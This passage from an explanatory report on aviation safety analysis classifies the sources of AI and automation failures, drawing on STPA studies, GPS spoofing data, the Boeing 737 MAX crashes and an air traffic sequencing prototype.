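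Regulators can reduce the downsides of caution by matching the review to the risk. Under EASA's approach, a tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies all its output, but it does if people rely on the output without that check. The FAA wants companies to start with less critical uses and build experience. Both policies allow some systems into service early, but neither helps much with a system whose main benefit lies in a critical function.

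A list of AI failures will always understate the harm done by delayed approval, because it includes accidents that AI contributed to but omits those that an unapproved system would have prevented. An analyst can correct for this by recording a missing safeguard as a political source of failure if the system existed, there was good evidence that it worked in the conditions of the accident, and it was awaiting an official decision. Without the requirement for evidence, any manufacturer whose product had been rejected could blame the regulator for a later accident.

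### Different rules in different countries

One aviation authority's approval does not always apply in other countries. Suppose the runway camera's maker retrains the network to correct its errors at night, and one authority approves the new version in March and another in December. For nine months, aircraft under the second authority fly with a known fault, and a pilot who moves between the two fleets may expect the corrected behaviour from the old version. The failure mode is still a wrong position without a warning, and its political source is the delay between the two approvals.

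Barr and Imroz compare policy in the United States, the European Union and China and find that they regulate AI in distinctly different ways. American policy is spread over executive orders, agency strategies and voluntary frameworks, while the EU has a general law. A president can revoke an executive order quickly. The FAA placed its roadmap within a national framework that included a 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. However, the FAA's authority over aircraft does not depend on that order.

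A project led by the University of Southampton, with George Washington University and the Australian National University, studied such differences in aerospace, shipping and communications in the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia between March 2024 and July 2025. RAi UK's *AI Regulation Assurance in Safety-Critical Systems* summarises two of the project's workshops. The American workshop, in September 2024, covered trust, risk management, aviation and maritime safety, and regulation in different countries. It concluded that knowledge has to be built both bottom-up, through work within one industry such as the FAA's roadmap, and top-down, through general programmes for evaluating AI.

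The Australian workshop, in March 2025, examined AI that monitors maritime radio. In Britain, the project worked with the Maritime and Coastguard Agency on the same case, and its published summaries list no separate British workshop. The case has some relevance to aviation, since software that listens to air traffic radio could also miss a distress call in an unfamiliar accent. It is of little use for understanding cameras or flight controls.

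*AI Regulation Assurance in Safety-Critical Systems* (Williams, 2025) lists themes that emerged from the project, including whether regulators should anticipate problems or react to them, whether the public accepts a technology, how culture affects ideas of safety, and how civilian and military regulation influence each other. The project's workshops did not measure how often any of these contributes to a failure.

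The last theme suggests a possible source of failure, because the project's aims of protecting military advantage and being open with the public can conflict. If an air force finds that a vision system fails over snow, it may classify the finding so that an enemy can't exploit it. A civilian manufacturer that uses the same network then gets no warning, and its drones also fail over snow.

### Military urgency

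In war, governments will accept more risk from untested systems. Commanders may reasonably field a drone after two weeks of trials if the alternative is to leave soldiers without one. Failures usually happen when the drone meets conditions that the short trials left out and that its crew has not been trained to handle. The source of such a failure is political if the government decided to skip further trials, and organisational if the developer had time for them but skipped them to save money.

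Urgency can also change how people use a system that passed its tests. The Patriot specialists assumed that crews would restart the computer often. That might have held for years in peacetime, but a crew expecting a missile attack has good reason to keep its radar on.

Deploying software quickly is sometimes safer than delaying it for more tests, as was probably the case for the software that planned flights out of Kabul in 2021. An analyst should therefore record what the government knew, which tests it skipped and what it expected to gain.

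### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Satellite navigation signals are very faint when they reach an aircraft. A *jammer* overwhelms them with noise, so the receiver loses its position. A *spoofer* sends counterfeit signals, and the receiver may calculate a false position that looks normal. In guideword terms, jamming causes an omission and spoofing causes a wrong value. Spoofing is usually more dangerous because the crew may not notice it.

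Armed forces interfere with satellite navigation signals mainly to protect themselves against drones and guided weapons, but the interference also affects civil aircraft nearby. The International Air Transport Association found that airliners lost GPS signals more than three times as often in 2024 as in 2021. OPSGROUP, a network of pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 by August. Sweden's transport agency counted 55 reports of interference in 2023 and 733 in roughly the first eight months of 2025. Part of the Swedish increase may reflect better reporting, because crews have become more alert to the problem. Norway and Finland have raised the matter at EASA's meetings with its member states.

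A false position can affect several aircraft systems. The navigation computer may use it to steer, and the aircraft may broadcast it to controllers and other traffic. The terrain warning system compares the position with a stored map, so it can issue a warning to climb over flat land or fail to issue one near a mountain. After several false alarms, a crew may switch the system off, leaving the aircraft without terrain warnings even after the interference ends. A small drone is often worse off because it may have few other ways to navigate.

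A runway camera could help because it does not need satellites. But if the aircraft is designed to use the satellite receiver's position whenever the two disagree, spoofing would make it discard the camera's correct position. Comparing two sources can reveal a disagreement but not which source is wrong. A third source, such as inertial navigation, can often identify the wrong one. Inertial navigation calculates movement from the aircraft's own accelerations, and its error grows slowly over time.

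A monitor of operating conditions, like the one Dario and colleagues built, has the same weakness if it takes the aircraft's position from satellites. A spoofer could make it reject valid images or accept images from outside the operational design domain.

Interference can also corrupt the training data. Makers often need to know exactly where an aircraft was when its camera took each picture, and satellite navigation is a convenient way to record this. If a spoofer shifted the recorded positions by five metres during some of the nine nights of test flights, the network would learn from wrong positions. It could then repeat the error years later at an airport far from any conflict. Checking the recordings against a surveyed line on the runway would reveal the shift.

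The source of a jamming or spoofing failure depends on who transmits the signal. A lorry driver who carries a jammer to hide from an employer is a societal source, while an army that jams a border region is a political one, even if the receiver fails in the same way. Investigators often can't prove who was responsible, in which case they should record the actor as unknown. They should also ask what the airline knew, because if it had received fifty reports of spoofing on a route and had not trained its crews for it, the failure also has an organisational source.

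## What safety engineers tend to overlook, and how to look for it

An ordinary FMEA of the runway camera would have no row for a regulator that lacks a specialist, or for a crew that has switched off its terrain warnings. Several researchers have looked for sources of failure that safety procedures leave out, mostly through interviews and reviews of past projects. Their work is useful for finding the gaps, but it does not measure how often engineers miss something.

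### Eleven risks from ten experts

In *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) asked what new risks AI is likely to bring to aviation. They interviewed ten experts on aviation safety, AI or both, for about an hour each. Four specialised in human factors, three in avionics and three in software. Eight were in Europe, five worked in the public sector, and they averaged 22 years in aviation. Hayes and Skogstad coded the interviews by topic, then sorted the material into the five sources of risk in SOTEC, the scheme Macrae built from the Uber crash.

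This gave eleven risks, which Hayes and Skogstad compared with the common AI challenges in EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). According to AIN's news report *EASA Updates Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2023), those challenges include quality assurance frameworks, managing knowledge and data, and the predictability of AI behaviour. The two lists overlap considerably, but Hayes and Skogstad identify four issues as additions to EASA's.

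| SOTEC source | Risk | Singled out as an addition |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Technology changes faster than safety assurance can follow | Yes |
| Organisational | Nobody is sure who answers for a bad outcome | No |
| Organisational | Pilots' and controllers' jobs change, so they need new ways to learn them | No |
| Technological | Existing certification does not suit AI | No |
| Technological | People expect AI to behave like a person | No |
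| Epistemic | AI has few rare emergencies to learn from | No |
| Epistemic | AI specialists do not know aviation's safety culture | No |
| Epistemic | Hands-on knowledge disappears | Yes |
| Epistemic | Investigators cannot trace how AI contributed to an incident | No |
| Cultural | Developers rely on how work should happen, not on how it does | Yes |
| Cultural | AI challenges the belief that experts can establish safety in advance | Yes |

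Actual work can differ from official procedure through tacit non-compliance, in which people routinely break a rule and nobody objects. One interviewee described cockpits where certified systems sit next to uncertified ones that pilots are not supposed to use as their main source of information. Pilots do so anyway because the uncertified systems are more attractive. If analysts classed a wrong position on an advisory display as minor because they assumed the crew steers by another instrument, that severity class is too low when the crew steers by the advisory display.

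Engineers who once settled a question by examining an aircraft in the factory may now consult an AI-generated model instead, and gradually lose the hands-on knowledge they need to tell when the model is wrong. The interviewee who described the uncertified cockpit systems also pointed out that sensors don't record much of what happens in an emergency. A pilot may notice an odd smell or vibration that isn't in the data, so an AI system trained on that data can't take it into account.

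All the regulators in the study worried about how quickly AI changes. A manufacturer may spend five years developing and testing a component, then change it only if something goes badly wrong. With AI, a regulator may have to judge a new version before anyone knows how the last one performed in service.

The remaining issue is the belief that a certified aircraft is safe if its crew follows the procedures. One interviewee called this "a kind of social hypocrisy" because safety specialists know that certification and procedures each cover a limited number of situations.

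Hayes and Skogstad observe that current aviation certification and risk management detect these four issues less well than the others. Certification compares a design with a written standard, and a risk procedure usually starts with a hazard that can already be described. Neither is suited to finding unofficial habits in the cockpit. Hayes and Skogstad cite Hardy and Maguire, who found that established processes direct an organisation's attention to where it has traditionally seen risk.

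This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. Hayes and Skogstad did not check whether finished safety assessments omitted the four issues. People inside or close to the industry identified all eleven risks, so the knowledge exists even if the procedures don't cover it. A regulator can also leave a subject out of its roadmap for reasons other than overlooking it. The sample was too small to compare professions or countries, as Hayes and Skogstad acknowledge. SOTEC also has no category for weather or terrain, so the coding was unlikely to reveal environmental sources of risk.

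The interviews are therefore better treated as leads than as findings about AI. For example, one interviewee overstated a limitation of machine learning by saying that it turns everything into general rules and does not remember special cases. Large networks can memorise individual training examples. A better-founded worry is that the data contains few emergencies.

EASA has since begun to address some of these concerns. In its September 2026 paper, it suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, what the system should not be used for, and how anyone would detect misuse. An authority that asks pilots these questions, as well as the manufacturer, has a fair chance of finding the unofficial use of an advisory display.

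### Where developers draw the boundary

The same narrowness appears in research projects meant to make AI safer. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from a programme on assuring autonomous systems, including two on aviation and one on satellites. Only one of the 22, on AI for ambulance dispatch in Wales, used a method for understanding the wider work system. Its researchers observed and interviewed staff, then mapped the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings that the AI would join.

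The figure of one in 22 depends on what counts as such a method. Three other projects used STPA, which can cover much of the same ground if the analysts draw the control structure broadly enough. Preston and colleagues also judged the projects afterwards, by a standard the researchers had not set out to meet. In one of their examples, a project on fruit-picking robots listed hazards and scored their severity, but it was unclear whether anyone had considered the whole farm. The review shows what researchers chose to study, but cannot show that the unstudied parts would have caused accidents.

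Machine-learning developers, who may supply the learned component, often have little experience of safety engineering. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who worked at six companies and whose jobs included managing the social and ethical risks of AI. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then asked how the methods might apply to a system the practitioner knew.

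The practitioners liked the structure of both methods. They noticed that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system, while STPA made them start with the people affected and what those people could lose. But they expected STPA to need more training and more cooperation between teams. They also described obstacles that neither method removes. Product teams earn credit for launching products, and the people who assess a component may have no power to change it. One researcher said a major challenge was knowing who was in the room, because the team's experience limited the risks it could imagine.

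The practitioners interviewed were giving first impressions, had no safety expertise, and mostly worked at large companies. They discussed risks such as unfair treatment rather than crashes. The interviews are useful evidence about the obstacles, which the practitioners knew first-hand, but weak evidence about how well FMEA or STPA works.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues against two glossary definitions in the first *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote about general-purpose AI. The report defines a "system" as AI models and other components, such as interfaces and content filters, but not the people who use them. It defines "safety" mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. This definition of a system leaves out user training, operating rules and outright bans on some uses, so analysts are less likely to consider them as remedies.

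Dobbe gives the example of a weather prediction model used in aviation. Its mistakes are usually tolerable because pilots receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A better model would be more reliable, but safety also depends on keeping the measurements and the training.

This criticism applies less to aerospace engineers than to AI companies, since a functional hazard assessment already starts with the aircraft rather than the software. But safety analysis in aviation still often covers only the aircraft and its crew. Leveson, by contrast, includes management, law, licensing, public sentiment and "political and social processes" in system safety.

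*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares a well-known technical list of AI safety problems with real cases, including the Uber crash. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. A technical reading of the crash would miss this if it blamed only the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian, or assumed that Uber had no way to supervise the operator. The paper concludes that reports hardly ever attribute such failures to a technical malfunction alone. A few prominent cases can't establish how often that is true, but the Uber case shows that engineers can't assume a safeguard is used just because it exists on paper.

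### What STPA found, and what it cost

The FAA commissioned a more direct comparison of methods, described in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). About 20 specialists from the FAA, EASA, Brazil's aviation authority, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that separate teams had already assessed by standard methods. The organisers then revealed safety problems that had appeared in service, which neither group had known about, and compared them with both sets of results.

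The specialists found real flaws in designs, requirements, human interactions and operations that the standard assessments had overlooked. In a survey at the end, more than two-thirds of those who answered each question favoured STPA. Everyone who answered thought it better at exposing assumptions about automation and human behaviour.

The comparison favored STPA more than it may appear. It used systems that had had unexpected problems in service. The standard methods had probably already missed something in those systems, so choosing them put those methods at a disadvantage. Thomas and Van Houdt do not report what the standard methods found that STPA missed, and their main results are opinions rather than counts of flaws. Thomas co-wrote the handbook on STPA, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA.

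Thomas and Van Houdt also collected cases from industry. In one, engineers applied STPA to an engine control system that had already passed its reviews and two years of flight tests. They found a single cause that could produce a catastrophic failure, plus 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and several late design changes followed. Similar control systems on other aircraft, approved without STPA, later shut down both engines unexpectedly on two occasions. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the causes matched those in the earlier analysis. Failures in service that match an earlier analysis are better evidence than a survey, but this case concerns conventional automation and the account comes largely from Thomas.

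Another case compared STPA with a functional hazard assessment of an unmanned aircraft that detects and avoids other traffic. Different expert teams applied the two methods. The functional hazard assessment did not cover five of nine types of unsafe coordination between controllers, which accounted for about 45 per cent of the known dangerous scenarios. In the other four types it missed 55 per cent. If both percentages refer to the same set of scenarios, the total it missed was

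0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.75,

or about three-quarters. But STPA had supplied the scenarios in the comparison, so it could hardly have missed many of them itself.

There is less evidence on how much time and money STPA takes, and Thomas and Van Houdt do not report either for their own exercises. They advise every team to include a facilitator, normally someone with years of experience leading large STPA projects, but the FAA did not yet have enough staff with such experience. L3Harris, one company in their collection, reported finding relevant hazards six times as fast as with standard techniques, but it had difficulty training people without expert instructors.

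In *Hazard analysis of aircraft inspection by drone assistant system using STPA*, Khail, Vidalie and Chopart (2025) analysed a drone that helps pilots inspect an aircraft before flight. The work took three months, including the time to learn STPA, and identified 85 unsafe control actions and 327 scenarios that could lead to a loss. They found that the control desk could send a flight plan without waiting for the operator to validate it, and that the drone had no software to update its stored data after an inspection, so it might follow an old plan. They had not yet compared these results with a standard hazard analysis.

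The total of 327 scenarios mostly reflects the method's template. For each of the 85 unsafe actions, the analysts considered four places where the trouble might arise: the controller, the feedback, the path of the command and the controlled process. One scenario for each combination would make 340. The two design flaws are a better measure of the value of those three months than the number of scenarios.

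Most of the flaws identified in the FAA evaluation concern machines, crews and operations, so it offers little evidence that STPA finds flaws with political sources. STPA can find such flaws if analysts look for them. In one case from the collection, Brazilian Air Force researchers applied STPA to military aircraft certification itself and found gaps that the certification authority then corrected.

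### A search procedure

These studies suggest a way to look for missing sources, although nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. The first step is to draw the control structure from STPA, extending it up to the regulator and, if the regulator depends on somebody else's budget, to the government. For the runway camera, the structure should also include the camera's maker and any supplier of the network.

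Missing feedback deserves attention first. Suppose pilots notice on some dark approaches that the camera has placed the centreline too far left, and they steer back by hand without reporting it. The airline then sees only safe landings, the maker has no reason to collect more night images, and the regulator has no reason to reconsider the approval. The drawing would show that no information about corrected errors reaches any of them. An FMEA of the camera probably wouldn't reveal this.

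The analyst then writes down the assumptions behind each link and asks who could make each one false. This is often someone other than the person relying on the assumption.

| Assumption | Who could change it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots compare the camera with the runway lights | Crews, through habit; the airline, by cutting training | Watch approaches in a simulator and in service |
| The training images cover dark runways | The maker's managers, by stopping test flights | Count the images and separate approaches by lighting |
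| The installed network is the approved one | The supplier, by sending an update | Compare version records before flight |
| Somebody at the regulator can judge the dataset | Legislators, through the budget; the regulator, through hiring | Ask who reviewed it and what they questioned |
| Pilots report errors that they correct | Airline managers, by punishing or ignoring reports | Compare reports with flight recordings |

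The next step is to interview people about how they actually do their work. Asking a pilot to describe their most recent night approach, what they looked at first, and what they did when two instruments disagreed is more useful than asking whether they follow the procedure, which invites a yes. Analysts can ask an experienced controller what new colleagues have to learn that isn't in the manual. They should interview people without their managers present and make sure that the answers can't lead to punishment. They should also talk to mechanics and to the engineers who prepare the data, because people outside the cockpit take shortcuts too.

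An interview can reveal a habit without showing how common it is. If three pilots say they steer by an advisory display, the analyst can look for the same habit in simulator sessions or recordings. Some departures from procedure can keep aircraft safe. A controller may ignore a tool's advice because it regularly leaves too little space between aircraft, and forcing the controller to comply would remove the only protection against that error. One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees called air traffic control "barely controlled chaos". Interviews probably matter most there, because so much of the work depends on quick judgement.

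Someone from outside engineering should help from the beginning, such as a controller, an accident investigator, a sociologist or a lawyer who knows how the airline buys software. Preston and colleagues recommend mapping everyone who uses or influences a system, which would show whose knowledge the team lacks. The outsider should have a definite task, such as explaining how each of the five assumptions in the table could become false within two years. They also need access to documents and a right to an answer. Without these, they may have as little effect as the appointed devil's advocates in the experiments that Kroll and colleagues cite.

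Finally, the analyst traces each finding to a failure mode and names someone to deal with it. For example, when crews do not report the errors they correct, the network keeps giving wrong positions without a warning. The airline's safety manager could handle the reporting problem, and the maker's data team could handle the missing images.

### Two objections to a wider search

Many engineers will object that they can't control political causes, and a software team indeed can't raise a regulator's budget or stop an army from jamming satellite signals. Recording problems that nobody has the authority to solve can also do harm, because managers may later treat the record as proof that somebody dealt with those problems. Practitioners in Rismani and colleagues' study had met a similar problem inside their own companies.

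But engineers can often make the system depend less on a political condition. If the regulator has no specialist to examine the night data, the maker can pay for an independent review, report night performance separately, or limit the camera to daylight. If jamming is likely, designers can keep satellite navigation from overruling the camera. Raji and Dobbe give a medical example. Privacy law kept the developers of IBM's Watson cancer adviser from getting patient records, so they built it on official guidelines and published studies, and its advice was often too general to help doctors. The developers couldn't change the law, but they could choose another task. According to Raji and Dobbe, IBM's most successful Watson health project used genetic data, which are structured and consistently recorded.

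Some findings have to go to someone with more authority, but the specialists in the FAA evaluation warned that a company has little reason to share a weakness found with a new method, because doing so may delay certification and invite questions that its competitors avoid. Engineers can't fix that alone. A regulator could help by accepting such findings early and not treating a company as less safe because it looked harder.

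The other objection is that a list that includes everything gives an analyst no guidance. Almost any social condition can be linked to an accident by a long enough explanation, and an analyst with 327 scenarios may already have too many. Dobbe's own paper goes from defining an AI system to discussing climate change and threats to democracy, which may matter greatly but would not help anyone assess a runway camera.

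A wide search can still produce a short final list. A practitioner in Rismani and colleagues' study thought that drawing a control structure would help limit the analysis, which people otherwise keep extending to every possible problem. An entry can stay on the main list if the analyst can trace it to a named failure mode, point to evidence for each step or a way to get it, and identify somebody who could act on it. For example, "Society trusts AI too much" fails this test, but "The airline dropped the simulator session on camera errors because managers believed such errors no longer happened" passes if the training records and the managers' own statements support it.

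Engineers can then use the severity class to decide what to investigate first. A doubtful path to a catastrophic failure may deserve a week of interviews before anyone looks into a well-supported path to a minor inconvenience. Engineers should put entries that fail the test on a separate list and set a date to review them, because an unlikely story about uncertified displays becomes serious once a few pilots confirm it.

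## Classifying two cases and checking the result

The five sources can be tested on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which have already been investigated, and on a prototype tool for air traffic controllers that is not yet in use.

### The 737 MAX crashes

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines were larger than the previous model's and in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight.

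MCAS was conventional software, but the crashes are instructive because investigators documented the decisions behind them in detail, and a company could make most of the same decisions about a neural network. The case can't test sources of failure specific to machine learning, such as sparse training data.

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the replacement read about 21 degrees higher than the sensor on the right. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moved. They landed safely. The captain logged several warnings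 but didn't mention the stabiliser or how the crew had stopped it.

A different crew took off from Jakarta the next morning on Flight 610, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept moving the stabiliser back with nose-up trim, then handed control to the first officer without explaining that the aircraft needed constant trimming. The first officer pulled on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force but did not trim enough. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, false readings from a left sensor activated MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The aircraft crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard.

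KNKT lists nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash in chronological order, without ranking them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) covers both crashes. It draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails, test results and contracts the House report cites are stronger evidence than its judgements about motives.

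For this classification, the system is the aircraft's automatic pitch control, including MCAS. The failure mode is a repeated, unneeded nose-down command, which would count as commission under the guidewords. The hazard is a dive from which the crew cannot recover. The table lists ten factors from the two reports, with one main source for each.

| Factor | Source | Reason for the coding |
|---|---|---|
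| MCAS acted on a single sensor | Technical | One false reading was enough to activate it |
| Lion Air's replacement sensor read 21 degrees too high | Technical | A repair shop had most likely calibrated it wrongly |
| A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | Technical | The software tied it to an optional display |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would counter an unwanted activation in time | Organisational | The company kept this assumption after a test pilot responded too slowly |
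| Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016 without repeating its failure analyses | Organisational | Programme managers approved the redesign |
| Boeing left MCAS out of pilots' manuals and training | Organisational | The company asked to remove it from the manual |
| The crew before Flight 610 did not log how they had stopped the stabiliser | Organisational, provisionally | Safety training spent too little time on identifying hazards |
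| Boeing employees acting for the FAA did not pass on safety concerns | Organisational | They worked for the company whose design they were checking |
| Boeing faced competition from Airbus and a customer that wanted to avoid simulator training | Societal | Buyers and sellers acted in a market |
| The FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual | Political | The FAA used its power to approve |

The customer, Southwest Airlines, had a contract that required Boeing to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA made pilots of the previous model train in a simulator for the new one. On 200 firm orders, that would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. The contract is a societal source under the rule for market pressure, but Boeing's response to it is organisational.

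None of the ten factors has an environmental source, although cold weather contributed to the first crash. KNKT found that Lion Air's original sensor became unreliable at low temperatures, which explains why it worked on a short, low flight and failed at cruising height. An airliner has to cope with that cold, so the environmental trigger points to a technical source in the sensor. Weather seems to have mattered even less in the second crash, since the aircraft took off in daylight and good visibility, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

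The first officer's failure to trim is an event, so it is not in the table. KNKT found that the first officer had shown similar difficulties in training and that Lion Air's remedial sessions had not corrected them. This finding would be another organisational entry.

An analyst comparing accidents should code the two crashes separately. Only the Lion Air crash involved a wrongly calibrated sensor and an incomplete log entry. Boeing also sent airlines a bulletin in November 2018 about unwanted nose-down movement, so the missing information in the manuals does not apply to the Ethiopian crew in quite the same way.

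### Two factors that fit more than one source

The assumption about pilots could be classed as either organisational or political. FAA guidance allowed four seconds for a pilot to respond to this kind of malfunction, and KNKT notes that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines. But in a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found the test result in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, but found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, airlines or pilots about it.

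A coder who starts with the guidance will choose a political source, because the regulator published the four-second figure, while one who starts with the test will choose an organisational source, because Boeing had evidence that four seconds was too short. They have coded different decisions, so the factor should be split into two entries.

The silence of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA is similarly ambiguous. In 2016 one of them raised concerns within Boeing about repeated activations and false sensor readings but did not tell the FAA. In a company survey that year, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". The source is organisational because the pressure came from their employer, but also political because they were exercising a public power that the FAA had delegated. Here too, the analyst can separate the employees' silence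 from the FAA's decision to rely on them. "Rule-breaking" would be the wrong label, because the committee acknowledges that not all such cases violated FAA rules or guidance.

These choices greatly affect the totals. In the table, one factor in ten is political. Recoding both ambiguous factors as political makes it three in ten, and splitting each in two makes it three in twelve. A claim that political sources caused 10, 30 or 25 per cent of the problem would therefore mostly reflect the coding method.

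The choice of report also matters, because an analyst who used only KNKT's report or only the House committee's would get a distorted picture. KNKT's nine factors concern design, manuals, maintenance, record-keeping and the crew, and none is mainly societal or political. The House committee's five themes include commercial pressure and Boeing's influence over the FAA. The committee was considering new laws, so it had good reason to look for problems that laws could fix. It gave less attention to how the crews worked together.

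Coding by source also shows which problems a repair leaves in place. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and stay inactive if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also limited MCAS to one command per event, small enough for the pilots to counteract. These changes would have prevented the Lion Air failure, in which the sensors differed by 21 degrees, but they do not prevent Boeing from keeping an unsafe assumption about pilots in its next system.

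### A landing-sequence assistant that has not entered service

The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) suggests the order in which aircraft should land and take off at an airport with one runway. Stroeve and colleagues used a prototype that was built for Alicante Airport in Spain but has not gone into operation there. A learned component predicts how many seconds remain before each arriving aircraft lands, and conventional optimisation software then works out the order. The developers trained that component on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic with roughly 10,000 landings.

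When ISA changes the order, the affected aircraft blink on the controller's screen for ten seconds, with a short reason such as an aircraft approaching too fast. Controllers accept the change by clearing aircraft in the new order, since there is no button for accepting it, and reject it by clearing them in a different order. If they do nothing, the new order stays on the screen, so a controller who looks away for twelve seconds could miss the whole signal.

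Stroeve and colleagues assessed ISA with a framework from HUCAN, a European research project on approving automation in air traffic management. Analysts rate each of the framework's ten areas as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and give several ratings if they cannot tell which applies. The table shows the ratings of ISA's final prototype in each area.

| Area | What analysts ask | Rating of the final prototype |
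|---|---|---|
| Safety | Do people, AI and other systems together keep accident risk low enough? | Acceptable or tolerable |
| Resilience | Can the operation adapt to expected and unexpected disturbances? | Acceptable or tolerable |
| Security | Can it withstand deliberate attacks, such as tampering with training data? | Not rated |
| Human factors | Can people understand the AI and work well with it? | Acceptable or tolerable |
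| Accountability | Can independent auditors check how developers and operators manage risks? | Acceptable or tolerable |
| Responsibility | Does a person or organisation answer for every decision? | Anything from acceptable to unacceptable |
| Liability | Who could face legal consequences after an accident? | Tolerable or unacceptable |
| Efficiency | Do the benefits justify the costs? | Tolerable |
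| Societal sustainability | Does the system respect fairness, privacy and meaningful work? | Not rated |
| Environmental sustainability | How much harm do the system and its supply chain do to the environment? | Not rated |

The analysts first establish how much authority the AI has, how mature the design is, and which areas and certification objectives apply. They then work through a seven-step cycle:

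1. Set the objectives, the scope and the criteria for an acceptable result.
2. Describe the whole system, including people, procedures and other equipment.
3. List conditions that may vary, from ordinary delays to rare breakdowns.
4. Combine these conditions into critical scenarios.
5. Assess each area in those scenarios.
6. Evaluate the results together, including conflicts between areas.
7. If the results are too uncertain, improve the data or methods and repeat the assessment.

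The results go back to the designers, who either revise the design at its current stage or take it to the next one.

#### Two scenarios

In one scenario, an arriving aircraft is first in the order and another is waiting to depart. ISA predicts that there is time for the departure and puts it first. A distracted controller misses the blinking, then notices the new order, hesitates and clears the departure too late. The arriving crew has to break off its landing to avoid a collision. ISA's prediction may have been correct, or it may have been wrong because the training data represented the wind poorly.

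In the other scenario, ISA moves an arrival ahead of a departure, but the controller disagrees and clears the departure first. If ISA was right, the arriving aircraft may have to break off its landing, but if ISA was wrong, the controller has corrected its mistake and the departure leaves on time. The controller does the same thing either way, so an analyst can't code the action as an error without knowing whether ISA was right.

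#### The ratings and what they changed

Stroeve and colleagues assessed an earlier prototype in five areas, but the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the three ratings in any area. For the final prototype, they ruled out an unacceptable rating for safety, resilience, human factors and accountability.

The evidence behind these ratings is uneven. Tower controllers used ISA in eight sessions in a realistic simulator, and specialists checked the design against 95 human-factors requirements. The accountability and responsibility ratings drew heavily on an interview with one company director. Stroeve and colleagues call the results illustrative. They also recommend new simulations with deliberately wrong sequences to test whether controllers would notice a dangerous suggestion, which the safety rating does not yet establish.

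The developers and managers accepted all the design advice. The safety advice was to show how certain each suggestion is and to train controllers to recognise conditions in which ISA is less reliable. The developers were also to improve the arrival predictor with data from real operations, make sequence changes easier to see and give explanations earlier. Controllers were to work without ISA occasionally to keep up their skills. The assessment did not clear ISA for testing in a real operational environment. Stroeve and colleagues do not report how a revised version performed, so the advice remains untested.

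The framework also showed a conflict between areas. Controllers found ISA rather cautious and sometimes inefficient, and it did not adapt to their individual styles. Adapting it to each controller might make them faster, but controllers on the same team could then receive advice based on different attitudes to risk. That could complicate teamwork and training, and make liability harder to settle after an accident.

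#### Comparing the areas with the five sources

The ten areas describe what a design should protect or achieve, while the five sources describe what could make it fail, so some of the names are misleading. Environmental sustainability covers harm to the environment, so wind appears in the cycle as a varying condition instead. Societal sustainability covers effects on people, such as loss of privacy, but not whether public or commercial pressure might weaken the design. Accountability and responsibility match organisational sources better. No area corresponds to political sources, although certification objectives bring the regulator into the assessment.

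An analyst can add the five sources when building the scenarios. For the distracted controller, the result might look like this:

| Source | Possible contribution |
|---|---|
| Technical | The predictor learned only from simulated traffic, and the signal stops after ten seconds |
| Environmental | The wind differs from the wind in the training data |
| Organisational | The airport has not trained controllers to recognise unreliable suggestions |
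| Societal | Airlines press the airport to handle more flights per hour |
| Political | A regulator approves the tool without a test of wrong suggestions |

The last two entries are conjectures that the ISA assessment did not examine. An analyst could look for evidence in the airport's contracts or the regulator's test requirements.

### Measuring agreement between coders

A second person can test whether the coding rules are clear by independently coding the same list of factors from the same documents. Suppose each coder assigns one source to each of 50 factors and they agree on 35, or 70 per cent. They would agree on some factors by chance even if neither had read the documents.

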